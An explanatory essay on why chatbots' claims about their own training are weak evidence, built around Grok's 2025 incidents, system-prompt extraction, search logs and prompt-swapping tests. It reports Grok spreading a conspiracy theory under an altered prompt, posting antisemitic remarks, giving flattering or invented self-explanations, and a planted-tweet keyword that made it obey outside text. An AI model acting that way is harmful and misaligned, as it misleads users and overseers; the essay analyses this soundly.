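# Language models' statements about their own training as evidence of why their behavior changed

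## What a chatbot has to go on when asked why it changed

Suppose a ChatGPT user in August 2026 asks the chatbot why its answers have become so short, and it replies that OpenAI trained it to be more concise. The reply fits the public facts rather well. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, August 6, 2026) describes an update to the model that paying subscribers use, meant to give more direct answers and to offer a correction where simple agreement would not help. The model kept its name. But OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether new training, new instructions or both had shortened the answers, and a chatbot that had not looked up the announcement would have had very little to base its reply on.

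A self-report is any statement a language model makes about itself. A causal self-report names a cause of the model's behavior, such as an instruction or a stage of training. Users and journalists often quote causal self-reports as explanations. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced one about its own training in May 2025 and later gave conflicting explanations of its suspension from the social network X. The value of such a statement as evidence depends on what information was available to the model when it produced the statement, which depends on how developers build and run the chatbot.

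### How developers build a chatbot

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model is trained to do this on books, code and web pages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but after training on enough text it favors "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked.

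A pretrained model continues documents and does not yet hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since documents often list several in a row. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model does more next-word prediction on a small, chosen set of dialogues where an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces the stages of OLMo 2, a model whose developers released the intermediate versions, and reports that supervised fine-tuning used about 0.6 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) against 4 trillion in pretraining, a ratio of more than six thousand to one.

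Then developers train the model on preferences. Human annotators compare two answers and pick the better one, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the compared pairs. Some laboratories generate the comparisons from a written set of principles. In current systems, reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains. So "I was trained to" could refer to any of several different procedures.

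Once the model is in use, the developer can steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation and that the user usually cannot see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one that the company's chatbot, Claude, gets at the start of every conversation provides up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviors. A new prompt takes effect immediately, without changing the model's weights. In 2025, when Aaron Snoswell reviewed the ways developers can influence a chatbot in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI was editing Grok's published prompts daily. Many chatbots can also search the web, and the software adds the results to the text that the model reads.

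The software around a model, its product layers, can change what a user gets without any change to the model. Filters block some requests and responses, and a router decides which of several models will answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that ChatGPT's safety router works message by message, so a question on a sensitive topic can bring in a different model for one reply. Developers deliberately combine protections in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

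Some layers of a chatbot product change its behavior invisibly. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the product made the model less effective on certain requests about building advanced AI and did not notify users. (Anthropic has since modified this.) One of the methods was the steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. A steering vector leaves no text for the model to read, so if a user had noticed the weaker help and asked about it, the model would have had no obvious way to find the cause.

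### What the model can read while it answers

While it composes a reply, the model can read the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any files or search results the software has added. Much of its apparent self-knowledge comes from this text. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the entry for November 9 gives the model's name and lists its sibling models. It also says that Anthropic suspended access to two of those siblings in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". Other lines say that the user may have switched models partway through the chat, or may have chosen Claude Fable 5 and had a safeguard redirect the question to Opus 5. Without those lines, a model asked why it sounds different today would lack the most important fact, that a different model is answering.

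The model also receives only the current version of the prompt. On October 30 the prompt listed biology, cybersecurity and research on language models as areas where Claude Fable 5.1 carried additional safety measures. Ten days later the corresponding sentence, now about Fable 5.2, listed only biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can compare the two entries, but they do not see everything either. For current models Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

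Out of the model's reach are its training data, the scores that its answers received during training, the developer's internal change logs, and the answers that its predecessor gave to other people. It may seem odd that a system should have no access to its own training, and the explanation lies in what training does to the weights. At each step the training program calculates how to shift every weight so that the desired text becomes slightly more probable, makes the shift, and goes on to the next batch of text. After *n* steps:

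final weights = starting weights + shift 1 + shift 2 + … + shift *n*

Training adds up an enormous number of shifts in a model's weights, and the individual shifts cannot be worked out from the total. In reinforcement learning, the score helps set the size and direction of a shift, but it ordinarily never appears as text in front of the model. The model uses its weights to produce an answer but does not inspect them. OpenAI says that models adjust their parameters and keep no copies of the texts they train on. That is a little too strong, since models can recite some passages that appeared many times in training, but a recited passage carries no record of when the model learned it or how it affected the model's behavior. Šekrst compares questioning the finished system to tasting ice cream, which tells you that it is sweet but not when the sugar was added.

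Timing is another, simpler obstacle. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026, according to the company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and released the model on June 9, so it could not learn from announcements, reviews or complaints about the released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, gives Fable 5.1 a cutoff of June 2026. Its training data could therefore have included something about its predecessor's launch but nothing about its own. This seems a likely source of confusion, because the models covered most in a new system's training data are older ones, some with nearly the same name. Developers can fill the gap by putting facts about the new model into the post-training dialogues or the system prompt, and the model can then repeat the facts the developer selected.

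### Three claims in one reply

"I've been trained to be more concise" sounds like a single statement. It contains at least three, and they demand very different knowledge.

"I give short answers" is a claim about a disposition. To make it reliably, a model would need an accurate picture of its behavior over a great many conversations, and it can usually see only one. It can count the lines in its earlier replies in that conversation, but beyond that it may be describing chatbots in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) compared what models reported about their behavior with what they did. Models' answers about themselves scored +0.24 on its measure of predictive accuracy. Answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at +0.28, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, at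 +0.35. If that holds widely, it casts doubt on even the most modest kind of self-report.

"I give shorter answers than before" adds a comparison, so the model would also need information about how the earlier version answered similar questions. Usually the only sign of a change in its context is the user's question, which presupposes the change. A conversation that continues after a model switch is a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models. A newer model could then read the old model's replies in the same chat. However, one chat is a small sample, and unless the text marks the switch, the model has no particular reason to attribute the earlier replies to another model.

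The statement "I give shorter answers because OpenAI trained me to" gives a cause for a behavior, so it implies that the answers would not have become shorter without that training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations of what drove a specific behavior from reports of a model's general properties. It tests explanations by editing the prompt and seeing whether the behavior changes. When the proposed cause is in training, the equivalent test is to train a second copy of the model without it and compare the two. For a commercial chatbot, normally only the developer can do this.

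Models can produce causal self-reports that sound careful. In interviews before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model's most frequent concern was whether its own self-reports were valid. It often said that it might be answering positively only because training had taught it to. That could easily be true, but the remark is itself a causal self-report about training, so the same doubt applies to it.

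A reply can get some of these claims right and others wrong. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and recorded the change as an update to the system prompt. A reply the next day stating that OpenAI had retrained the model to be chattier would have been right that the model was chattier and that this was new but, according to that record, wrong about the cause. A user who could confirm the first two claims from experience might well have believed the third too.

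### Developer records and behavioral tests

Developer records and behavioral tests are alternatives to a self-report as evidence. A developer record is what the developer knows or publishes about a change, including prompts, training data, reward design, change logs and incident reports. A behavioral test measures how a model responds to controlled prompts, without asking it to explain itself.

Developer records can settle questions that can't be answered from inside a chat. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. For those 25 days, some users had a model that thought for less time than they had asked for, and any explanation of what OpenAI meant to achieve by this would have been wrong. *It's infuriatingly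 hard to understand how closed models train on their input* (Willison, 2023) describes a dispute from March 2023, in which Google's chatbot Bard told someone that its training data included Gmail and Google firmly denied it. Google had an obvious interest in denying it, but it was also the only party that could check the data.

Published records have gaps and errors. For example, OpenAI corrected some of the medical results in its GPT-6 Astra card nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

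Behavioral tests are better suited to showing that a model changed, and by how much. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts matters a good deal in such comparisons. In another test, which measured resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI notes that the prompts came from attacks on earlier models, so those models were bound to look worse. It also ran that test without the finished product's filters, so the scores reflect the model's behavior more than what users encountered. Before-and-after tests also require access to the earlier model, and once a company retires it, outsiders may have only saved transcripts to compare with.

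A test of this kind does not identify the cause unless the tester changes one thing at a time, and for that the tester usually needs the developer's cooperation. Where good records and good tests both exist, it is not obvious what is left for the model's own account to add. Where they are missing, the account may be all that a user has, and then a great deal depends on where it came from. The same sentence about training can come from any of these sources:

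- instructions or other text that the model can read during the conversation;
- press coverage and online commentary, met in pretraining or through live search;
- invention, where the model produces a plausible explanation to fit the question;
- self-descriptions that post-training taught it to give;
- real but limited knowledge of its own dispositions.

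## Instructions the model can read: Grok's reports of its system prompt

The system prompt is almost the only part of a developer's work on a chatbot that the chatbot can read, so it can report an instruction correctly without any self-knowledge. In 2025 xAI repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt, sometimes with dramatic effects on its behavior, and the public learned of some of the changes from Grok's replies.

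### How an instruction gets into an answer

A system prompt often starts as a template, in which some sentences are fixed and others depend on the user's settings. xAI published Grok 3's template in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) gives it in Chinese translation. The line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and the line about remembering earlier chats appears only if memory is on. When a user sends a message, the software fills in the template, puts the resulting text before the conversation, and adds markers to separate the developer's words from the user's. The model receives the prompt, markers and conversation as one sequence.

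The instructions affect the model's output in the same way as the user's question, by making some continuations more probable and others less. An instruction to distrust the media makes distrustful sentences more likely. If the user asks to see the instructions, the most likely continuation may well be the instructions themselves. Language models copy text easily, because once a model has produced the first few words of a sentence that appears earlier in its context, each following word of that sentence becomes very probable. But a summary is also a plausible answer to the request, and so is a loose paraphrase with a few additions. The reader can't tell for certain from the wording whether the answer is a copy, a summary or a paraphrase.

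Grok produced a summary of its system prompt and something close to a copy within one week. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), a collector's page, contains the summary, an extraction dated April 23 with headings such as "General Instructions" and clipped phrases like "Edit images if instructed." *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (phrawzty, 2025), which a GitHub user posted on April 27, is written in full sentences addressed to the model and begins "You are Grok 3, built by xAI." Both list much the same abilities, so the summary seems to have been accurate, but it could not have shown exactly which words xAI used.

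A developer can also instruct a model to keep its prompt secret. xAI did not do so at the time. The Grok 3 prompt, which the website Jiangren reproduces, told the model not to mention its guidelines unless the user explicitly asked for them. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote in a post he later deleted, explaining that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. Willison (2025) preserved the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

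### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

That openness embarrassed xAI in February 2025, when several X users pointed out an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had not yet started publishing its prompts, so people got Grok to show them.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made it without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reverted the change once people noticed it, and Babuschkin said Musk "was not involved at any point". When Fortune asked Grok about Musk for Nolan's article, it answered that he "amplifies disinformation". This is consistent with a successful revert, but a single answer is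 weak evidence because Grok's answers vary.

This is the clearest case on record of a chatbot correctly reporting an instruction. Users quoted a specific sentence, and xAI acknowledged that it was there and removed it. xAI did not name the employee responsible, and the claim that nobody senior knew rests on Babuschkin's word. No one established how many answers the instruction had altered. Grok could not have settled any of this, since a prompt does not normally state who wrote it or why.

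### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. People had asked about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday (2025) that she posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and Grok replied on the same topic.

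Some users asked Grok why it was bringing up white genocide. "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real," it wrote in one reply, and in another it said the instruction conflicted with its design to give truthful answers. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, treated the replies as an admission that Grok's creator had told it to push the topic. He also gave good reasons for caution. He could not verify all the screenshots, many of the original posts had disappeared, and in one conversation Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. Many X users already suspected a hidden instruction by then, so a reply that drew on their posts may have been repeating their suspicion.

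Outsiders could reach the same conclusion without Grok's statements. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary, and inferred that someone had "hard-coded" the response. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists consulted by 404 Media also suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's output if one does not care what else it affects.

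xAI's explanation came late on Thursday. VentureBeat reprinted it in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The modification had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and, starting immediately, publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

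So Grok had been right that there was an instruction. The company did not quote it, name its author or give a motive. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that the statement did not call the person an employee. Its writer suspected Musk, who had been posting on the subject the day before, but conceded that there was no proof. If xAI's account is accurate, Grok was wrong on the point that mattered most to the public when it said its *creators* had instructed it, because the company had not approved the change. Grok could not have known this from its context window, where authorized and unauthorized instructions look the same.

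After the statement appeared, Grok gave a new explanation, telling a user that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14" and that the result "went against xAI's values". The date, the lack of permission and the reference to values all match the company's post, which Grok could have found on X. If xAI had removed the instruction by then, Grok's prompt no longer contained anything for it to report. The reply therefore does not confirm xAI's account, and "rogue employee" goes slightly beyond that account. When a journalist asked whether the employee was Musk himself, Grok said it doubted this because the boss would not need to sneak around, a reasonable argument that anyone could have made.

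### The "verbatim" prompt

The day after the outbreak, before xAI had commented, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared a conversation in which Grok produced what it described as the verbatim text of its new instructions. The text directed Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, treat the chant "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and make sure this perspective came through "even if the query is unrelated". According to Grok, the text had entered its system on Wednesday. Tufekci warned that all of this might be a hallucination.

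The text explains the strange behavior almost perfectly, but this is limited evidence that it is genuine. By Thursday anyone who had followed the story could have written an instruction to fit it, and language models are good at writing such text. Some details also look wrong for a copied prompt. A prompt has no obvious reason to record the day someone inserted it. The reply Golbeck received called the claim "highly controversial" and reported what "some argue" rather than accepting the claim as real, which matches the clause about complexity better than the main command.

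Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that Grok had invented the wording but had pieced together roughly what happened. Several of Grok's replies had referred to a "Post Analysis", and Fraser guessed that a separate model with access to search wrote this analysis and that the software then inserted it into Grok's context. If someone had given the instruction to that model instead of to Grok, a request to see Grok's system prompt would have turned up nothing unusual, but Grok would still have been reading text about South Africa before each answer.

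xAI's statement, which placed the change in the prompt of the response bot, favors an ordinary edit over Fraser's theory. It has too little technical detail to rule his theory out. As for the words that Tufekci obtained, xAI never confirmed them. Platformer made the right distinction at the time: the company had essentially confirmed the leading theory, and the text from Grok was still not to be trusted.

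### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

By publishing its prompts on GitHub, xAI had given outsiders a way to check the next incident without asking Grok, but this worked less well than expected. On July 6 or 7 (accounts differ), the company added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the new wording on the morning of July 8. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

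Willison's best guess, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, was that the new lines had caused the behavior. On July 12, a long explanation on Grok's X account attributed it to three other lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second instructed it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third instructed it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Willison noticed that the first line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and not keeping up.

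xAI wrote this explanation, though it could be mistaken for a self-report because it came from the account where Grok normally replies to users. Willison jokingly credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". The text uses "we" and describes how staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad responses went away. According to xAI, the three lines together made Grok match the mood of a thread, including any hate speech already in it, when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

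A chatbot could not have produced that account just by reading its prompt. Grok might have recited every line of its prompt in July without being able to tell that a request to sound human was causing the problem. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI's engineers knew the whole prompt and still had to run experiments to find the cause. Willison, who had read only the published part, made a sensible guess that differed from their finding.

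The programmer Ian Bicking objected that it was credulous to blame a prompt, because similar tweaks do not turn other companies' models into Nazis. His objection is reasonable and compatible with xAI's findings. Removing the lines may well have stopped the posts, but a model with different training might never have produced them with the same lines in its prompt. The ablations did not test this, because they compared prompts on only one model.

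Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, may also have falsely reported an instruction in July. An anonymous user asked for its system prompt, and it replied that it couldn't show it. The user then asked whether this was because the prompt explicitly told it not to, and it answered yes. Willison at first took this as evidence of a new secrecy. He later added that the interface might be at fault, because it seemed unable to display text wrapped in certain tags. If so, the model was only agreeing with a leading question.

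### The New York Times test

By the summer, there were many public examples of Grok's answers changing. In one, a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates (New England Public Media, 2025). These two answers alone don't show whether the change came from a new prompt, new training, different search results or chance.

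The New York Times examined the prompts separately in an article published in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, because it lets a customer supply a system prompt. They asked the same questions under each of the prompts that xAI had used at various dates. They analyzed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

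With its May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which permitted politically incorrect claims, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. When asked how many genders there are, the July 8 version answered "potentially infinite", while the July 11 version called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. By then, xAI had told Grok not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media.

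Across the whole set, the updates up to July 11 had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. (This is the newspaper's wording, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Decoder makes a different claim, that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics.) heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that the first update after the antisemitic posts pushed the answers well to the left, and that xAI undid this within days. On July 15 the company brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

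For comparison, the reporters asked the same questions of "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

The test isolates the prompt because it holds the model still. For each question, the reporters were in effect measuring

answer(same weights, July prompt) − answer(same weights, May prompt)

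Only the prompts changed, so any consistent difference must come from them, and the result contains no information about the effect of training. Measuring that effect would have required keeping the prompt and swapping the weights, and only xAI had the successive versions to do it. A user who compared Grok's live answers in May and in mid-July may have seen the effects of changes to both the prompt and the weights, because xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9. The Times took the leftward movement on social questions as a sign of how little control Musk has through prompts. Perhaps something in Grok's training counteracts the prompts on those questions, but this test could not show it.

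How closely the test recreated the real Grok depends on how complete the historical prompts were. If the reporters used the versions on GitHub, their July 6 prompt lacked at least one of the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. The unprompted version may also have had instructions. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (October 2026) reported on a study by Convovo and the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, who found that a request to Grok's API included about 1,240 extra tokens, possibly hidden instructions, that they could neither see nor remove. Willison had suspected something similar of OpenAI's API in 2025, because GPT-5 appeared to have a system prompt of its own. If Grok's API already added such text when the Times ran its test, the unprompted answers would not show Grok without instructions. The comparison between one historical prompt and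 another would still hold, because the addition would have been the same in every run.

Parikh's study applied the same logic to search results, which are also text that the model reads. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 American election races. Without web search, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time in the full set and in 24 of the 30 races without search. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was largely in its weights, while Grok's came mostly from what it searched for and found. These results give a little more evidence than the Times test could about what each model retained from training, but they don't show which stage of training was responsible.

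### Checking a reported instruction

An instruction that Grok quotes is either in its context or not, and more than one person can check. This makes it easier to verify than anything else a chatbot says about the causes of its behavior. The simplest check is to extract the prompt several times in separate conversations. Copies of a real prompt should match almost exactly, while an invented passage will tend to vary because the model samples its words at random.

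The Grok 3 extractions from spring 2025 pass this check quite well. A second page with the title *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated May 4, agrees with phrawzty's version from a week earlier except for small differences, such as a comma and the capitals in "PDFs", and one larger one. Phrawzty's copy has a sentence about memory directly after the one about web search, where the May 4 copy goes straight on to image generation. Grok probably didn't invent the sentence, because the template that xAI published later that month suggests that it appears only for users who have memory switched on.

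Agreement does not prove that the text came from the prompt. When someone got Grok 4 Heavy to print a set of instructions, Willison noted that it might have found the regular Grok 4's prompt by searching the web. This is more likely once a prompt has been published, because a search can then return the official text. (Grok was also looking up its own identity and Musk's opinions that month, which xAI tried to stop by adding more lines to the prompt.) An extraction is the strongest evidence when search is off and the text is still unpublished. Tufekci's extraction would have been far more convincing if a few other people had independently obtained the same words while the instruction was in use.

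It is better still if the developer publishes the complete prompt. xAI's repository holds templates for the chat assistant, the search features and the bot on X, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed it a year after its creation. The repository has let outsiders date changes and rerun old versions. But the July episode showed that the published prompt could differ from the one in use in the lines that mattered. A prompt with nothing suspicious in it also doesn't rule out that the developer caused the behavior, because developers can steer a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic did this openly in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge.

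Even a perfect report of an instruction describes the model's prompt, not its training. A chatbot that reads "do not blindly defer to the media" can accurately say it was told to be skeptical of the media, but the instruction doesn't support the claim that it *was trained* to be. The difference matters in practice because xAI could delete a bad line within hours, while a disposition in the weights stays until someone trains the model again.

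Sometimes the prompt includes a claim about training. The Grok 3 prompt on Jiangren's page contains the sentence "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." If a user had asked Grok how recent its training was, it could have repeated that line, and a later extraction of the prompt would have confirmed that the line was there. But the web pages and posts Grok could look up changed from day to day, while its weights did not.

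## Press coverage that the model repeats

Two weeks before the "white genocide" replies, Grok made a widely quoted claim about its training, not its instructions. According to Fox 5 NY's *AI bot Grok suggests facts 'clash with some MAGA expectations'* (2025), an X user told Grok on May 1, 2025, that "it looks like the smarter you get, the less MAGA likes your answers" and asked why. (MAGA is Donald Trump's political movement.) Grok replied that it aimed for facts and nuance, which some of Trump's supporters did not expect, and added, "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right".

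The question assumed that Grok was getting smarter and that conservatives liked it less as it did. The user offered no evidence for either claim. Grok could not compare itself with its earlier versions, but it accepted both claims and began its explanation with "as I get smarter".

Tangermann's *MAGA Angry as Elon Musk’s Grok AI Keeps Explaining Why Their Beliefs* quotes a follow-up in which Grok wrote that it knew xAI had tried this. Grok called the effort "likely driven by Elon Musk’s criticism of liberal AI bias" and by demand from conservative users. It cited a 2025 Washington Post article to show that it often debunks ideological claims, but gave no source for the claim about training.

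Another user asked whether Grok was admitting that xAI wanted a conservative propagandist. Grok answered no and wrote that the company aimed for neutrality. When someone pointed to its earlier words, it wrote that the attempt to appeal to the right was "part of their push for neutrality". By the next morning, Grok had given two rather different descriptions of the same training.

### What was already public

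The press had published both descriptions before Grok gave them. In February 2025 Business Insider reported how xAI instructs its data annotators, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. These annotators rate Grok's answers for use in training, and xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In one worked example, Grok answered that it is possible to be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic. xAI classed this as a violation of its principles because the answer should have remained "a hard yes".

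Late in 2024 xAI had also started a project it called "political neutrality". Annotators challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism, and trained it to watch for creeping political correctness. Four workers felt that xAI's methods heavily favored right-wing beliefs, and one said they seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Grok's phrase "appeal to the right" corresponds to the workers' opinion, and its phrase "push for neutrality" corresponds to the company's name for the project.

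Musk had also made his motive public. In December 2023 he blamed Grok's politics on the "woke nonsense" in its training data and promised that Grok would get better. After the release of Grok 3 in February 2025, he complained that the problem was tough to remove. Both remarks appear in The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking.’*, which summarizes a Washington Post report on how often Grok contradicted Musk. That may well be the article Grok cited.

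So Grok's claim could easily be true, but it adds nothing to the investigation, because anyone who had read the coverage could have written it. If Business Insider's sources had misjudged their employer, the article would have read the same, and a model that drew on it would have given the same reply. The training may also have left Grok with some knowledge of its own slant, but the reply would look no different if it had. A detail that was missing from the coverage and that xAI's records later confirmed, such as the share of training examples that concerned politics, would have added evidence. Without one, a reader who treats the investigation and the reply as two reasons for the same conclusion is probably counting one source twice.

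The reply goes beyond the investigation only in suggesting that the training fell short because of Grok's "focus on truth over ideology". This explanation flatters Grok and resembles xAI's advertising, since Musk had launched Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking".

Tangermann quotes a similar claim, in which Grok wrote that it had labeled Musk himself a top spreader of misinformation and that "xAI has tried tweaking my responses to avoid this". xAI had acknowledged the February 2025 prompt change and newspapers had covered it, which would be enough to produce that sentence. Grok left out xAI's position that one employee had acted alone.

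### Training text and live search

Press articles published before a model's training cutoff can be part of its pretraining text. If many articles about Grok and xAI share a theme, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Later articles can enter the model's context through a search or when a user pastes one in.

Live search strongly influenced Grok's answers in 2025. Shayne Longpre, who leads a research collective called the Data Provenance Initiative, told the Post that Grok 3 answered questions about the news using information from media outlets and popular X posts. In an experiment that February, Fabian Stelzer tweeted an instruction and a made-up keyword. Willison reported that when a user included the keyword in a question, Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI product. The same method could presumably have made Grok repeat a planted confession about its training.

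Dates are the easiest way to tell the routes apart. Oracle's *xAI Grok 3*, the documentation for a cloud service that offers the model, lists a knowledge cutoff of November 2024. If the bot on X ran the same version, its pretraining data could not have included the Business Insider investigation or any 2025 newspaper article. When it cited one on May 1, it had either found a mention of the article while answering or made up a citation that happened to fit. But Musk's 2023 complaints are old enough to be in the training data, and they alone could have suggested that xAI wanted a less liberal Grok.

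Citations are a limited guide to whether a model is repeating press coverage, because the model determines which links appear in its answer. xAI's *Citations*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes the links that Grok places in its answer from a complete list of the addresses it came across while searching. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar arrangement for its models and notes that the complete list is often longer. An answer with no links may therefore still come from press coverage, and a link may support only part of the text around it, as with Grok's reference to the Post.

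A search log records more than either kind of citation because it can include the model's queries as well as what it found. The sample code in xAI's *Web Search* prints every search as Grok makes it, and OpenAI's log usually includes the query too. None of the articles about the May replies reproduces a log, so readers can't tell from them whether Grok had just looked up the Business Insider story.

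Anyone with access to the model can also repeat the question with search off. xAI states that Grok has no knowledge of current events beyond its training data unless the programmer enables search tools. If Grok 3 had repeatedly given the "appeal to the right" reply without those tools, the 2025 coverage would not have been needed to explain it. Older coverage in its training data might still have been the source, so this test can rule out live search but not all press coverage.

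OpenAI has an option that turns off live internet access, but the model can still read cached and indexed pages, which may include the article in question. A programmer who wants no search at all has to leave out the search tool. Blocking individual sites is less effective, especially with Grok, because xAI allows only five excluded domains per request.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In July 2025, search logs showed that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's views, which it had not mentioned in its answers. Shortly after the release of Grok 4, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. While it worked, it displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, it consulted 29 of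 Musk's tweets and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports replicating this on his first attempt. The log showed a web search for Musk's stance on the conflict, then a search of Musk's posts on X with the query "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 tweets, and Grok again answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its earlier posts on the subject, found no recent ones, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine".

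None of the questions in these runs mentioned Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches when Grok 4 was asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when it was asked about the best type of mango.

The log is better evidence than an explanation from Grok would have been. To search, the model has to write a query, which ordinary software then runs and displays. The log contains that query, so it doesn't depend on the model describing its own behavior correctly. An explanation is more generated text and may not match what happened. If a user had asked Grok why it chose Israel, it might have given a historical argument and left out Musk, and without the log the user would have had no reason to object.

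The log shows that Grok had Musk's posts in its context, but not whether they determined the answer. To find out, someone would have to remove the posts and ask the question again. The log also doesn't explain why Grok searched for them. The display included a reason, that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", but the model generated this text, so it deserves no more trust than a reply would.

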